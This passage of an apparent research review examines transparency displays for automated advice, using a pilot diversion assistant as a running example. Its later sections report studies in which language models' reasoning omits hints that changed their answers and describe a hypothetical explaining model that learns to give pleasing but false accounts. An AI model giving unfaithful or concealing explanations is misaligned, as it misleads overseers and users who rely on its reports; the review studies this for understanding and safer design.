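Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero.

Haag's results do not show that operator displays are useless, because choosing a label for a case is a different job from supervising a plant. An operator may need to know what a machine will do next, which most classification tasks don't require. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because they could carry over what they had learned. This rule would exclude the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. Within classification, however, the small effect is fairly consistent. When Haag removed five extreme results, most of the variation between studies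 disappeared and the average effect was still only 0.10.

The choice of baseline would matter just as much for the diversion assistant. A manufacturer might show that pilots with the assistant and its coloured table choose better airports than pilots with paper charts. To show that the table helps, the manufacturer would need to compare the pilots who have the table with pilots who receive the same recommendation without it.

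### Accepting more and checking less

Operators can become more accurate overall while becoming less vigilant. Suppose an automated assistant gives pilots 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. With a plain screen, the pilots accept 72 of the right ones and reject five of the ten wrong ones, so they judge 77 correctly. With a fuller screen, they accept 81 of the right ones but reject only four of the wrong ones. They now judge 85 correctly, which an experimenter would report as better performance, even though they catch one fewer mistake.

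Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their earlier studies, transparency improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad but also made them more inclined to agree with advice in general. They improved more at accepting correct advice than at rejecting incorrect advice. In another study they cite, people with a more transparent display rejected less of the incorrect advice and were worse at telling it from correct advice.

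*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also found no overall change in how often people rejected wrong advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display did help people reject it when the automation was often wrong, but not when it was highly reliable. Similarly, in two experiments by Short, 208 and 163 participants used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, and seeing the raw data tended to help more when the forecasts were less reliable. These results are discouraging for aviation, where designers aim for very reliable systems and the remaining errors are rare.

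One plausible reason is that people take a detailed display as a sign that the advice is sound and do not study the details. Consistent with this, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that more transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but people checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. The researchers count this as a benefit, which is reasonable if the checks people skipped were redundant. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency made people with better attentional control more accurate but did not help those with poorer control.

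The most useful check for the pilot diverting from Hamburg is to call air traffic control and ask whether Hanover has space. A fuller table of runways, weather and fuel would give the pilot more correct information about Hanover, but it might also make the call seem unnecessary.

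## Whether the right information depends on the task

Pooled averages can hide differences between tasks. Experiments can show these differences more directly by keeping the automation much the same while varying what people learn about it, when they learn it, or what they have to decide. The best evidence that the right information depends on the task would be an experiment in which the same information helped with one decision but not another.

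### Before the work or during it

Designers can explain a system before people use it, or give them information about each recommendation as it arrives. EASA's guidance on timing allows for both, and Pharmer and colleagues tried both with students who steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision while software advised them to turn left or right. The rules of the sea, as the students learned them, call for a right turn that passes behind the other ship, but a left turn is sometimes safer. In an earlier experiment, the software's advice was based only on safety and efficiency, and students often rejected its advice to turn left.

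For the new experiment with 72 students, the researchers added the right-turn rule to the software's calculation and told the students so beforehand. The software gave correct advice on 28 of the 32 trials that needed a turn. Students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier experiment. Someone who knows that the calculation includes the rule can reasonably infer that there is a good reason when the software advises breaking it. The students also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85%, so the explanation did not simply make them more willing to follow any advice.

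But this is weak evidence for explaining things in advance, because the software changed at the same time as the instructions, and no group used the new software without the explanation. In another passage, the paper gives 63% as the earlier figure for left turns, which would mean there was no improvement. It is also inconsistent about whether the students steered more safely. A proper test of timing would give one group a sentence about the rule before they started and show another group the same sentence on the screen.

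A follow-up with 56 students had a proper control group. Everyone learned in advance what the software considered, and half also saw a percentage for its confidence in each recommendation. Those who saw the percentage followed the advice 75.3% of the time, and the others 72.2%. Neither this difference nor those in safety and trust were significant.

The percentages may not have been informative enough to help. On the hardest problems, the software showed 65–69% confidence and was right about 59% of the time. On the easiest, it showed 75–80% and was never wrong. Both groups also followed the advice less on harder problems, so they could apparently tell when to be careful without seeing the percentage.

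Tatasciore and colleagues found a clearer reason why confidence information might not help. In their vehicle experiment, half the students also saw whether the software was "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). When they saw "somewhat confident", students rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the same students how the software had reached its recommendation did make them more accurate, so the kind of information mattered even though the task stayed the same.

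They contrast this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to accept wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. When advice is right 60% of the time, rejecting all of it works worse than accepting all of it, so a low-confidence warning is useful mainly to people who can check the advice another way. The pilot diverting from Hamburg could call air traffic control, so "60% confident" beside Hanover might be worth showing even though a similar label did not help the students.

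### With and without a recommendation

Experiments on transparency usually show people an explanation together with the advice it explains. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations with and without the advice. In the 2025 study, 142 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each mission. One group saw only the basic data. Another also saw a bar chart of the software's final scores for each vehicle, and a third saw the chart and the factors behind each score, such as traffic on the route. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. The software recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time.

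The extra information improved students' accuracy by about half a standard deviation when they had a recommendation, and made no detectable difference when they had to decide without one. This looks like the dependence on the task that a purpose-relative definition predicts, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The researchers had also predicted the opposite, that the information would help people more when they had to decide without a recommendation.

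The results for speed are firmer. On average, students with a chart took 17.8 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 14.2 for students without one. But students with the fullest chart took 15.7 seconds, compared with 19.9 for those with the simpler chart, and they also reported a lower workload. A likely reason is that someone who sees the factors can compare them with the map instead of redoing the calculation to check a final score. Removing the factors to save the operator time could therefore slow the operator down.

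Gegoff and colleagues call the extra information "transparency" only when it accompanies a recommendation, so the same bar chart counts as transparent in one half of the session and only as informative in the other. This definition seems too narrow, because in both halves the chart shows how the software calculated its scores and the students had to say whether those calculations were accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it only slightly supports the idea that people examine the information less closely when they also have advice.

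### When the advice is often wrong

The usefulness of an explanation can also depend on how often the system makes mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment with 193 people and a similar vehicle task, in which the software was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Some participants saw only its final scores, and others saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the information was accurate, and the researchers counted them as correctly accepting advice only if they got both right.

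When people saw only the final scores, they were worse at accepting correct advice from the less reliable software, but when they saw the calculations, they did about equally well at both levels of reliability. The statistical test showed this difference clearly. The difference also makes sense, because people may distrust all the advice from a system they know often errs, and seeing the calculations lets them recognise the good advice.

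The fuller display did not have the same effect on wrong advice. With the less reliable software, people who had it rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations. With the more reliable software, they rejected 65%, and people with the simpler display rejected 67%. The interaction between display and reliability was not significant, although Tatasciore and colleagues later read the results as showing that the display helped at low reliability. At 90% reliability, each person saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so the percentages at that level come from few decisions.

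Suppose a company tests an early version of the diversion assistant that is often wrong, and pilots who see the full table accept more of its good advice than pilots who don't. By the time the assistant is reliable enough to sell, pilots may accept its good advice even without the table, so the table would help much less. Anyone who claims that a display is transparent for a certain purpose should therefore say how reliable the system was in the test.

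### Letting operators choose

If people need different information for different decisions, designers could let them choose it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the vehicle task and software that was right 80% of the time. In one experiment, 73 students completed 50 missions with a simple display, 50 with a fuller one and 50 in which they chose between them. They chose the fuller display 39% of the time, mostly for missions they had rated as harder. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. Twelve students never chose it.

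In another experiment, 88 students could open the fuller display with a click at any time during a mission. They did so on 43% of missions, and 21 students never did. In both experiments, people were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when it was fixed.

The acceptance rates in the 73-student experiment seem at first to show some benefit. Students accepted 88% of the correct advice with the simple display, 92% with the fuller one and 91% when they could choose. But people can accept more correct advice just by agreeing more often. Researchers separate this tendency from the ability to tell good advice from bad with two measures:

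*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*H* is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and a lower *c* means they are more inclined to accept advice of either kind. Someone who accepts 88% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice has a *d′* of 1.43. Someone who accepts 92% and 49% has the same *d′*, so they are no better at judging the advice and only accept more of it.

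The students' results followed this pattern. Their *d′* did not differ significantly between the displays, but *c* fell from −0.30 with the simple display to −0.48 with the fuller one and −0.42 when students could choose. They also rated their workload higher in the part of the session where they had to choose.

These results are not strong evidence against giving operators a choice. The fuller display had not improved students' judgement even when they always had it, so being able to choose it was unlikely to help. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined results from their group's experiments with this task, fuller displays improved accuracy on average. But having a choice can't help a pilot who doesn't suspect that the assistant ignores traffic.

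Reminding people to look carefully may not solve this. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which the software showed participants a reminder to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust seemed inappropriate. The reminders did not improve accuracy, but a fuller display did.

### Airline pilots who checked less

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed a study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, in which airline pilots checked diversions less when a NASA flight planner showed them more information. The planner helps someone on the ground choose airports for several aircraft at once. It estimates the risk of each runway using an algorithm from NASA's earlier Emergency Landing Planner. In a simulation, 12 airline pilots used the planner in six scenarios under time pressure and had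 to divert six aircraft in each.

The simplest version recommended a runway and gave its length, distance and type of approach. A fuller version added the chance (for example, 55%) of landing successfully on the first attempt. The fullest also gave reasons, such as conditions along the route or on the approach. In all three versions, pilots could look up the weather reports and airport charts that the planner had used.

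Pilots trusted the planner most when it gave reasons and least when it gave only a recommendation. With only a recommendation, they looked at the weather or charts behind 62–65% of the recommendations, compared with 28–44% when they also saw the chance of success, with or without reasons. When that chance was high, they asked about other airports for 37–38% of the aircraft, compared with 74% when they had only the recommendation. When the chance was low, they kept looking for alternatives about three-quarters of the time. Pilots seem to have used the percentage to decide where to focus their effort.

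The reasons made little further difference to what the pilots did. They may also have explained the planner poorly, because one pilot later suggested a decision method that was effectively the one the planner already used. According to the paper's summary, pilots agreed with the planner more as transparency increased, but the effect was not statistically significant. They agreed with it 73–95% of the time.

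Whether these results are a success depends on what the explanations are for. If they are meant to increase acceptance, the results are encouraging. The planner always recommended the best option its algorithm could find, so by that standard every extra check took time without improving the choice. Someone with six aircraft to land has good reason to skip such checks. Sadler and colleagues wanted to reduce the workload of ground operators and worried that people who distrusted the planner would not use it in an emergency.

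The same results may be a failure if the purpose is to catch errors. Suppose the planner makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and pilots spot every wrong one they check. Pilots who check 64% of recommendations, about the rate with the simplest version, will catch about six of the ten errors. Pilots who check 37%, roughly the average for the fuller versions, will catch about four, but they will make 270 fewer checks, nearly all of them on correct recommendations. An airline might accept more missed errors in return for fewer checks if an error meant a longer bus ride for the passengers, but not if it meant landing on a runway that was too short.

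The experiment did not include recommendations that were wrong by the planner's own standard, so it can't show how many errors pilots would catch. The weather reports and charts the pilots could check were the planner's own sources, so reading them could expose a mistake in how it used the data but not a factor it had left out. The main factors Sadler and colleagues list include weather, runways, terrain and the number of people living under the approach path, but not traffic. The pilots also made their decisions without talking to air traffic controllers. If a recommended airport had been as full as Hanover, even the most careful pilot in the experiment would probably not have found out.

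### Army aviators with an extra panel

The US Army's aeromedical laboratory has recommended hiding the automation's reasoning from busy pilots by default. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment with 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. They had to watch warning lights, tune radios, track a moving target and balance fuel tanks, all at once. Software estimated their workload and could take over a task when their workload was too high or hand one back when it was too low. In half of the runs, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds the software used. The software made the changes itself in half of the runs and only suggested them in the other half, leaving the decision to the aviator.

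Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, harmed situation awareness and did not increase trust. They recommend reserving such information for training, or for when pilots ask for it. This would fit the nuclear start-up experiment, where separate displays seem to have drawn operators' attention away from the plant.

However, the averages in the report do not clearly support its conclusion. The aviators rated their workload about the same with and without the panel. Once the report's reversed scoring is undone, they appear to have handled the four tasks more efficiently with the panel. On questions about what would happen next, they scored 0.54 and 0.72 out of 1 with the panel and 0.21 and 0.36 without it, although the text states that hiding the panel helped. They understood the current situation less well with the panel, mainly when the software took over tasks without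 asking. Unless the table contains errors, the case for hiding the panel is much weaker than the report suggests.

The panel also let aviators adjust how the software made its decisions, so the experiment varied their control over the automation as well as their information about it.

The evidence is better for software that asks before taking over a task. Aviators scored 0.82 and 0.85 on understanding the situation when they decided for themselves whether to hand over a task, and 0.57 and 0.70 when the software acted on its own. Part of this gain may be memory, since one question was about which tasks had been automated, and people may remember this more easily if they pressed the switch themselves.

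As with the NASA study, it is unclear what should count as success. Vogl and colleagues treated looking less at an automated task as a sign of trust, and they considered a drop in "over-monitoring" an improvement. But they had set the software to score only about 80% on most tasks, so aviators may have had good reason to keep checking it. Less monitoring is good if the purpose is to free aviators for other work. To know whether it is safe, the researchers would also have had to measure how many of the software's mistakes the aviators noticed.

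### Clutter, practice and expertise

The strongest evidence is that the value of information depends on which outcome matters. In several of the student experiments, fuller displays helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice, and NASA's pilots trusted the system more but checked it less. There is also good evidence that the benefit depends on how reliable the system is. It is much less certain that people need different information for different kinds of decision, because the experiment that tested this most directly found no significant difference. The ship experiments don't settle whether it is better to explain a system before people use it or while they do.

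Clutter may also explain some of the differences between experiments, because an extra panel takes up space and attention whatever it contains. Vogl and colleagues could have tested for this by giving some aviators a panel of the same size with irrelevant information. In the experiments where students chose their own display, Tatasciore and colleagues avoided clutter and delays so as not to discourage them from choosing a fuller display. On a real flight deck, a fuller display might cover something else the pilot needed.

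Practice could also change the results. When Tatasciore and colleagues mixed simple and fuller displays, the fuller displays helped students accept correct advice in the second half of the session but not in the first. The session lasted two and a half hours, including training, whereas a pilot might use the same assistant for years. With experience, pilots could learn to find the figure they need in a crowded table, but they could also stop reading the table once they learn that it is nearly always right.

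Most of the participants were students, who knew little about the task beyond what the researchers taught them that day. Pilots know things that the software doesn't account for, such as how quickly nearby airports fill up when a large one closes, so an explanation that is useless to a student might be enough for a pilot to spot an omission. Pilots may also need less explanation of what they already understand, such as landing limits. Neither the NASA nor the Army experiment tested whether professionals would catch bad advice more often with a fuller display. Researchers could test this by giving airline pilots a few recommendations like Hanover, varying what the assistant discloses, and letting the pilots call air traffic control.

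## Whether what is conveyed must be true of the inner workings

An explanation can suit the pilot's task and arrive in time but still be wrong about how the software chose Hanover. Some researchers require an explanation to match the computation that produced the output, while others accept a partly false one if it helps the person using it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a dilemma between accurate accounts that no one can use and friendly stories only loosely connected to what the model did.

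### One process or two

The dispute hardly arises for a valve controller, because its display shows the same numbers that the controller acts on. The display can still be wrong, such as when the valve has stuck and the display shows the position the controller ordered. But an engineer knows what the number should represent and can inspect the valve.

A neural network also contains numbers that a screen could display, but they would mean little to a pilot. Designers therefore use a second process to produce the explanation, such as a simpler model fitted by LIME, and that process can make its own mistakes. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes a hypothetical car in which one model drives and another explains its actions. If developers train the explaining model on how well users receive its explanations, it may learn to produce the ones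 people like. The car might stop whenever it rains because of a fault, while its passengers read that it stopped for a red light.

A language model can write both an answer and an explanation of it, but the explanation is another output and may not match how the model reached the answer. Sarkar (2024) argues that these texts are therefore not really explanations, though they can still prompt people to think critically.

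Faithfulness is the degree to which what is conveyed matches the process that produced the output, regardless of whether the output is good. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain in which a model approximates the world and an explanation approximates the model. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. An explanation of why the diversion assistant chose Hanover could therefore be perfectly faithful even if the airport had no room for another aircraft.

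Oh and Jin add that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not show how the world works. Suppose the network favours airports where the airline has ground staff. A faithful explanation would reveal this preference, but it would not establish that ground staff make a diversion safer.

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Process explanations describe where an output came from, and rationalising explanations give reasons for thinking it is right. A pilot can use both. Hanover's long runway is a good reason to land there even if runway length had no effect on the network's output. The screen misleads the pilot only if it presents the runway as the reason the network recommended Hanover.

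### The case for simplifying

Philosophers of science have traditionally required an explanation to be true. Páez thinks this requirement is usually impossible to meet for opaque models, and argues that people can understand things without meeting it. An engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge is relying on a theory that is strictly false, but can still understand why the bridge fell. Páez judges an account by whether it is "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase taken from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. It is not enough for users to find the account helpful, because Páez also wants a simplified model to be as faithful as possible and its limitations to be fully disclosed.

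Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a good simplification from a deceptive one. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so ignoring it makes the important relationships easier to see. A model of nitrogen pollution built by the Dutch health institute in 2021 also contained a deliberate falsehood. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later abandoned. Unlike the simplification in the gas law, this one distorted what people wanted to learn from the model.

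Sullivan tests explanations of AI against a theory that allows a simplification to distort only what makes no difference to the result. Under this theory, the diversion assistant's explanation could leave out a factor that had no influence on the ranking. Traffic is such a factor, so an explanation could follow the rule without mentioning traffic, which is what the pilot most needs to know about.

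The comparison with the gas law also assumes an informed reader. Physicists know that the law fails at high pressure and which equation to use instead, but few pilots would know where a LIME explanation stops being accurate. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, regard simplified models as useful for teaching trained professionals to predict a system's decisions and how it might break. They are more doubtful about giving people the same models as explanations. In a later version of the work, which Páez quotes, they warn that a local approximation is incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst to someone who does not understand its limits.

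### What a convincing false account can do

Rudin, who wants developers to replace black boxes in high-stakes work, argues that explanations of them "must be wrong". If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. A simple account of a complicated model will therefore be inaccurate somewhere, but the inaccuracy may not matter to a particular user.

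The effect on reliance is a more serious problem. Suppose the network ranked Hanover first because the airline has a contract there, but the explanation gives the weather as the reason. The pilot checks the weather, finds that it is good, and accepts the recommendation with more confidence than before, although this check could not have revealed the role of the contract. Without an explanation, the pilot might have compared Hanover with Berlin instead.

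There is some evidence that this can happen. Sullivan cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations manipulated users' trust, and work by Slack and colleagues, who hid the most important factor in a decision from both LIME and SHAP, another popular method. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people trust explanations too much and rely too heavily on systems that seem transparent, which leaves them open to deceptive explanations even when those explanations follow recommended practice. They show this in a user study. None of this work involved pilots, who may know enough to spot a poor explanation, but a pilot who confirms that the weather at Hanover is good still cannot tell that the network ignored it.

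### Changing the input to test an explanation

Engineers can test an explanation even if they cannot interpret the network's inner workings. If the explanation is that Hanover beat Berlin because of its weather, they can run the same case again with worse weather at Hanover. If Hanover's score does not change, the explanation is wrong. They can also remove the factors that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same, a test Sullivan calls elimination.

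The result can be ambiguous. If either good weather or good ground connections alone was enough to keep Hanover in first place, worsening only the weather would leave the ranking unchanged, even though weather had contributed to it. Comparing the scores as well as the ranking would help.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies the idea to language models by adding a word to the input. In its example, a model judges a sentence saying that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains that this seems generous. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the judgement changes and leave it out otherwise.

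Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had the models make the changes themselves. Each model classified a text, then edited it as little as possible so that its own classification would reverse. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model and measured faithfulness as the share of edits that worked:

*F* = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*f*(*x*′ᵢ) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ)].

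Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer for the original text, *f*(*x*′ᵢ) is its answer for the edited text, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. A complete rewrite could reverse almost any classification, so the researchers also measured how much of the original text remained after editing.

The tests covered ten models from two older open families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on judging how two sentences relate logically. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, since faithfulness cannot exceed 100%, but it suggests that small models are particularly poor at identifying what drives their answers.

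In one condition, the researchers asked the models to name the key evidence before editing the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, which made the explanations more reasonable by human standards. But the edits were also less likely to reverse the classification, so the explanations were less faithful. EASA requires explanations to be valid but doesn't suggest how to show that they are. A company that asked pilots whether its explanations seemed sensible could end up choosing the less faithful method.

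### Image explanations and random weights

Researchers found in 2018 that a plausible explanation could have little to do with the model. Many methods for explaining image classifiers produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the classification. A map that highlights a bird looks convincing whether or not the network used that part of the picture.

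In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested such methods by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and comparing the new maps with the originals. The weights store what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when they do. In the simplest case, a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ show how sensitive the output is to each input. They are therefore themselves the explanation, and changing them changes it.

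According to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights, even though these methods had scored well on other measures of quality. Adebayo and colleagues also proposed training a network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a bird might be labelled "car". A map that looked the same after this training could not be showing what the network had learned about birds.

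*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task and the images. It used constructed pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object when the network was trained and gave a visibly different map when the network had random weights. The method's original failures therefore do not show that it is useless everywhere. Passing the test is also only weak evidence for a method, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the picture.

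### A true account that hid a mistake

Even a faithful account of how a model works can make people worse at catching errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some people saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model was a simple weighted sum, so the formula described it exactly.

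In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model predicted each apartment's price from either two or eight facts about it. People guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the prediction, but on ordinary apartments they did not follow the model significantly more closely than people who had the eight-fact model without its formula. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions.

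The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result in a second experiment, in which they divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country.

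The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates of all the prices before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who received a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, for whom seeing the formula made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment, much as the start-up displays may have distracted nuclear crews from the plant. Another possible cause is that people without the formula wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout. They guessed that it would predict a lower price, and in the first two experiments this guess was still on the screen when they gave their own price.

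The participants were members of the public working with one kind of model, so professionals might do better. The researchers could see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. A certifier with plenty of time could search the diversion assistant for bad recommendations in the same way. A pilot might gain more from a short warning that the situation is unusual, or from choosing an airport before seeing the assistant's choice.

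### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a direct record of how they reached the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether the text mentions what changed a model's answer. Twelve models with publicly available weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with a written hint, and Young checked whether their reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

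Young used two checks. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
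| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All of these hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods disagree most in cases involving the professor's opinion. A word search counts any mention of that opinion, but a model can mention it and then give a different reason for its answer. Whether this is a faithful account depends on what the reader needs to know. Someone checking for outside influence might be satisfied with the mention, but someone who wants to know why the model chose the answer would be misled.

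Models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Some of the apparent omissions may not be real ones, because almost any change to a question can change a model's answer, and the hint may not have been the cause.

The models acknowledged the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A rougher word search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which left little reason to discuss the hint again. Either way, if a language model wrote the diversion assistant's advice and the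 screen showed only its final answer, the pilot could miss an influence that the model had plainly stated in its reasoning.

Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were much more faithful. Young measured whether models mentioned a hint, while Kalyvas and colleagues measured whether models could find an edit that reverses a classification. Kalyvas and colleagues also compared models within the same family, while Young's models differed in how their developers had trained them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) adds, as its title indicates, that faithfulness also depends on how a cue reaches the model. A high score on exam questions would therefore be poor evidence that a model would explain its diversion advice faithfully.

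### How true an account has to be

A definition of transparency relative to a purpose must still require that what is conveyed is true. Otherwise, a false story that persuaded pilots to accept good recommendations quickly would count as making the assistant transparent. Such a story might be a useful decision aid if the pilots land safely, but it would convey nothing about the assistant's inner workings, and it would stop being useful when a recommendation was bad and the story led the pilot to check the wrong thing.

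An account of an automated system must be true wherever an error could change what the user decides, and the user must know where it stops being accurate. How strict this condition is depends on the decision. Requiring the account to match the computation exactly would be too strict, since it would rule out every account short enough for a pilot to read.

The pilot can accept an explanation that rounds the weights and omits minor factors, but it must correctly identify which factors put Hanover first and what would change the recommendation during this flight. It must also disclose that the assistant ignores traffic. Designers can list a neural network's inputs with certainty even when they cannot explain how it combines them, so this warning, the most important one for the pilot, does not depend on LIME or any other post hoc method. If the designers cannot verify an explanation of the ranking,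 they can leave it off the screen and keep the warning.

The certifier needs an explanation that holds across all the flights the assistant is meant for, with a measured error rate. In research that Sullivan cites, the best method of its kind matched the black box only about 85% of the time. Even a 95% match over 10,000 test cases would leave 500 in which the explanation does not match the network, and these might be concentrated in snowstorms or airport closures.

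A certifier also needs more than an explanation that matches the network's output. Suppose a network is explained as rejecting short runways when it has actually learned to reject small airports. Small airports usually have short runways, so the explanation would nearly always predict the network's output. It would fail at a quiet former air base with a very long runway, which the network would reject even though it might be the best place to land. A certifier should treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it on the network with cases like this one.

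The investigator wants to know what happened on one flight, so an account that is usually right is not enough. With the recorded inputs and the exact software version, an investigator can rerun the case, changing one input at a time. Páez points out that nobody can assign responsibility for a harmful decision from the model's past accuracy alone, and a new explanation from a simplified model would not settle it either. If a language model wrote the advice, its reasoning is worth keeping, but Young's results give good reason not to treat it as a complete account of the cause. The investigator also needs the explanation the crew saw, even if it was false, because it may show why they accepted Hanover.

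## How transparency for a stated purpose could be measured

The pilot, the certifier and the investigator need different accounts of the same diversion assistant, so anyone measuring its transparency would have to score it separately for each. Most existing measures produce a single score for everybody, and few test whether people have learned anything about the system.

### Counting, rating and asking

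The simplest method is to count the items a company discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclosed where their training data came from and how much computing power they used. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

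A count like this is good at showing what companies don't disclose. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. But the count weights every indicator equally for every reader. A hospital choosing a model would probably care more about that overlap than about the energy used in training, yet a company can gain a point by disclosing either.

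The average had fallen from 58 in 2024, but it is hard to tell how much less open the companies had become. The team changed its indicators for the first time and made several harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the decline does reflect less openness, since AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

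An expert can also rate the interface, for instance by comparing a screen with the levels of the SAT model or IEEE 7001. This requires no users, so designers can do it early. But designers disagree about which SAT level a piece of information belongs to, and a screen could get the top rating while being too crowded for a pilot to read.

Asking users at least starts from what they want. In their survey on generative AI, Smith and colleagues put the importance of each feature on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said their tool had it. They left anyone who was unsure out of that percentage. If 40 people in 100 said that a chatbot showed its sources, 10 said it did not and 50 did not know, this method would put availability at 80%. People can also be wrong about how well they understand a system, and their ratings may mostly reflect confidence.

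### Testing people on a task

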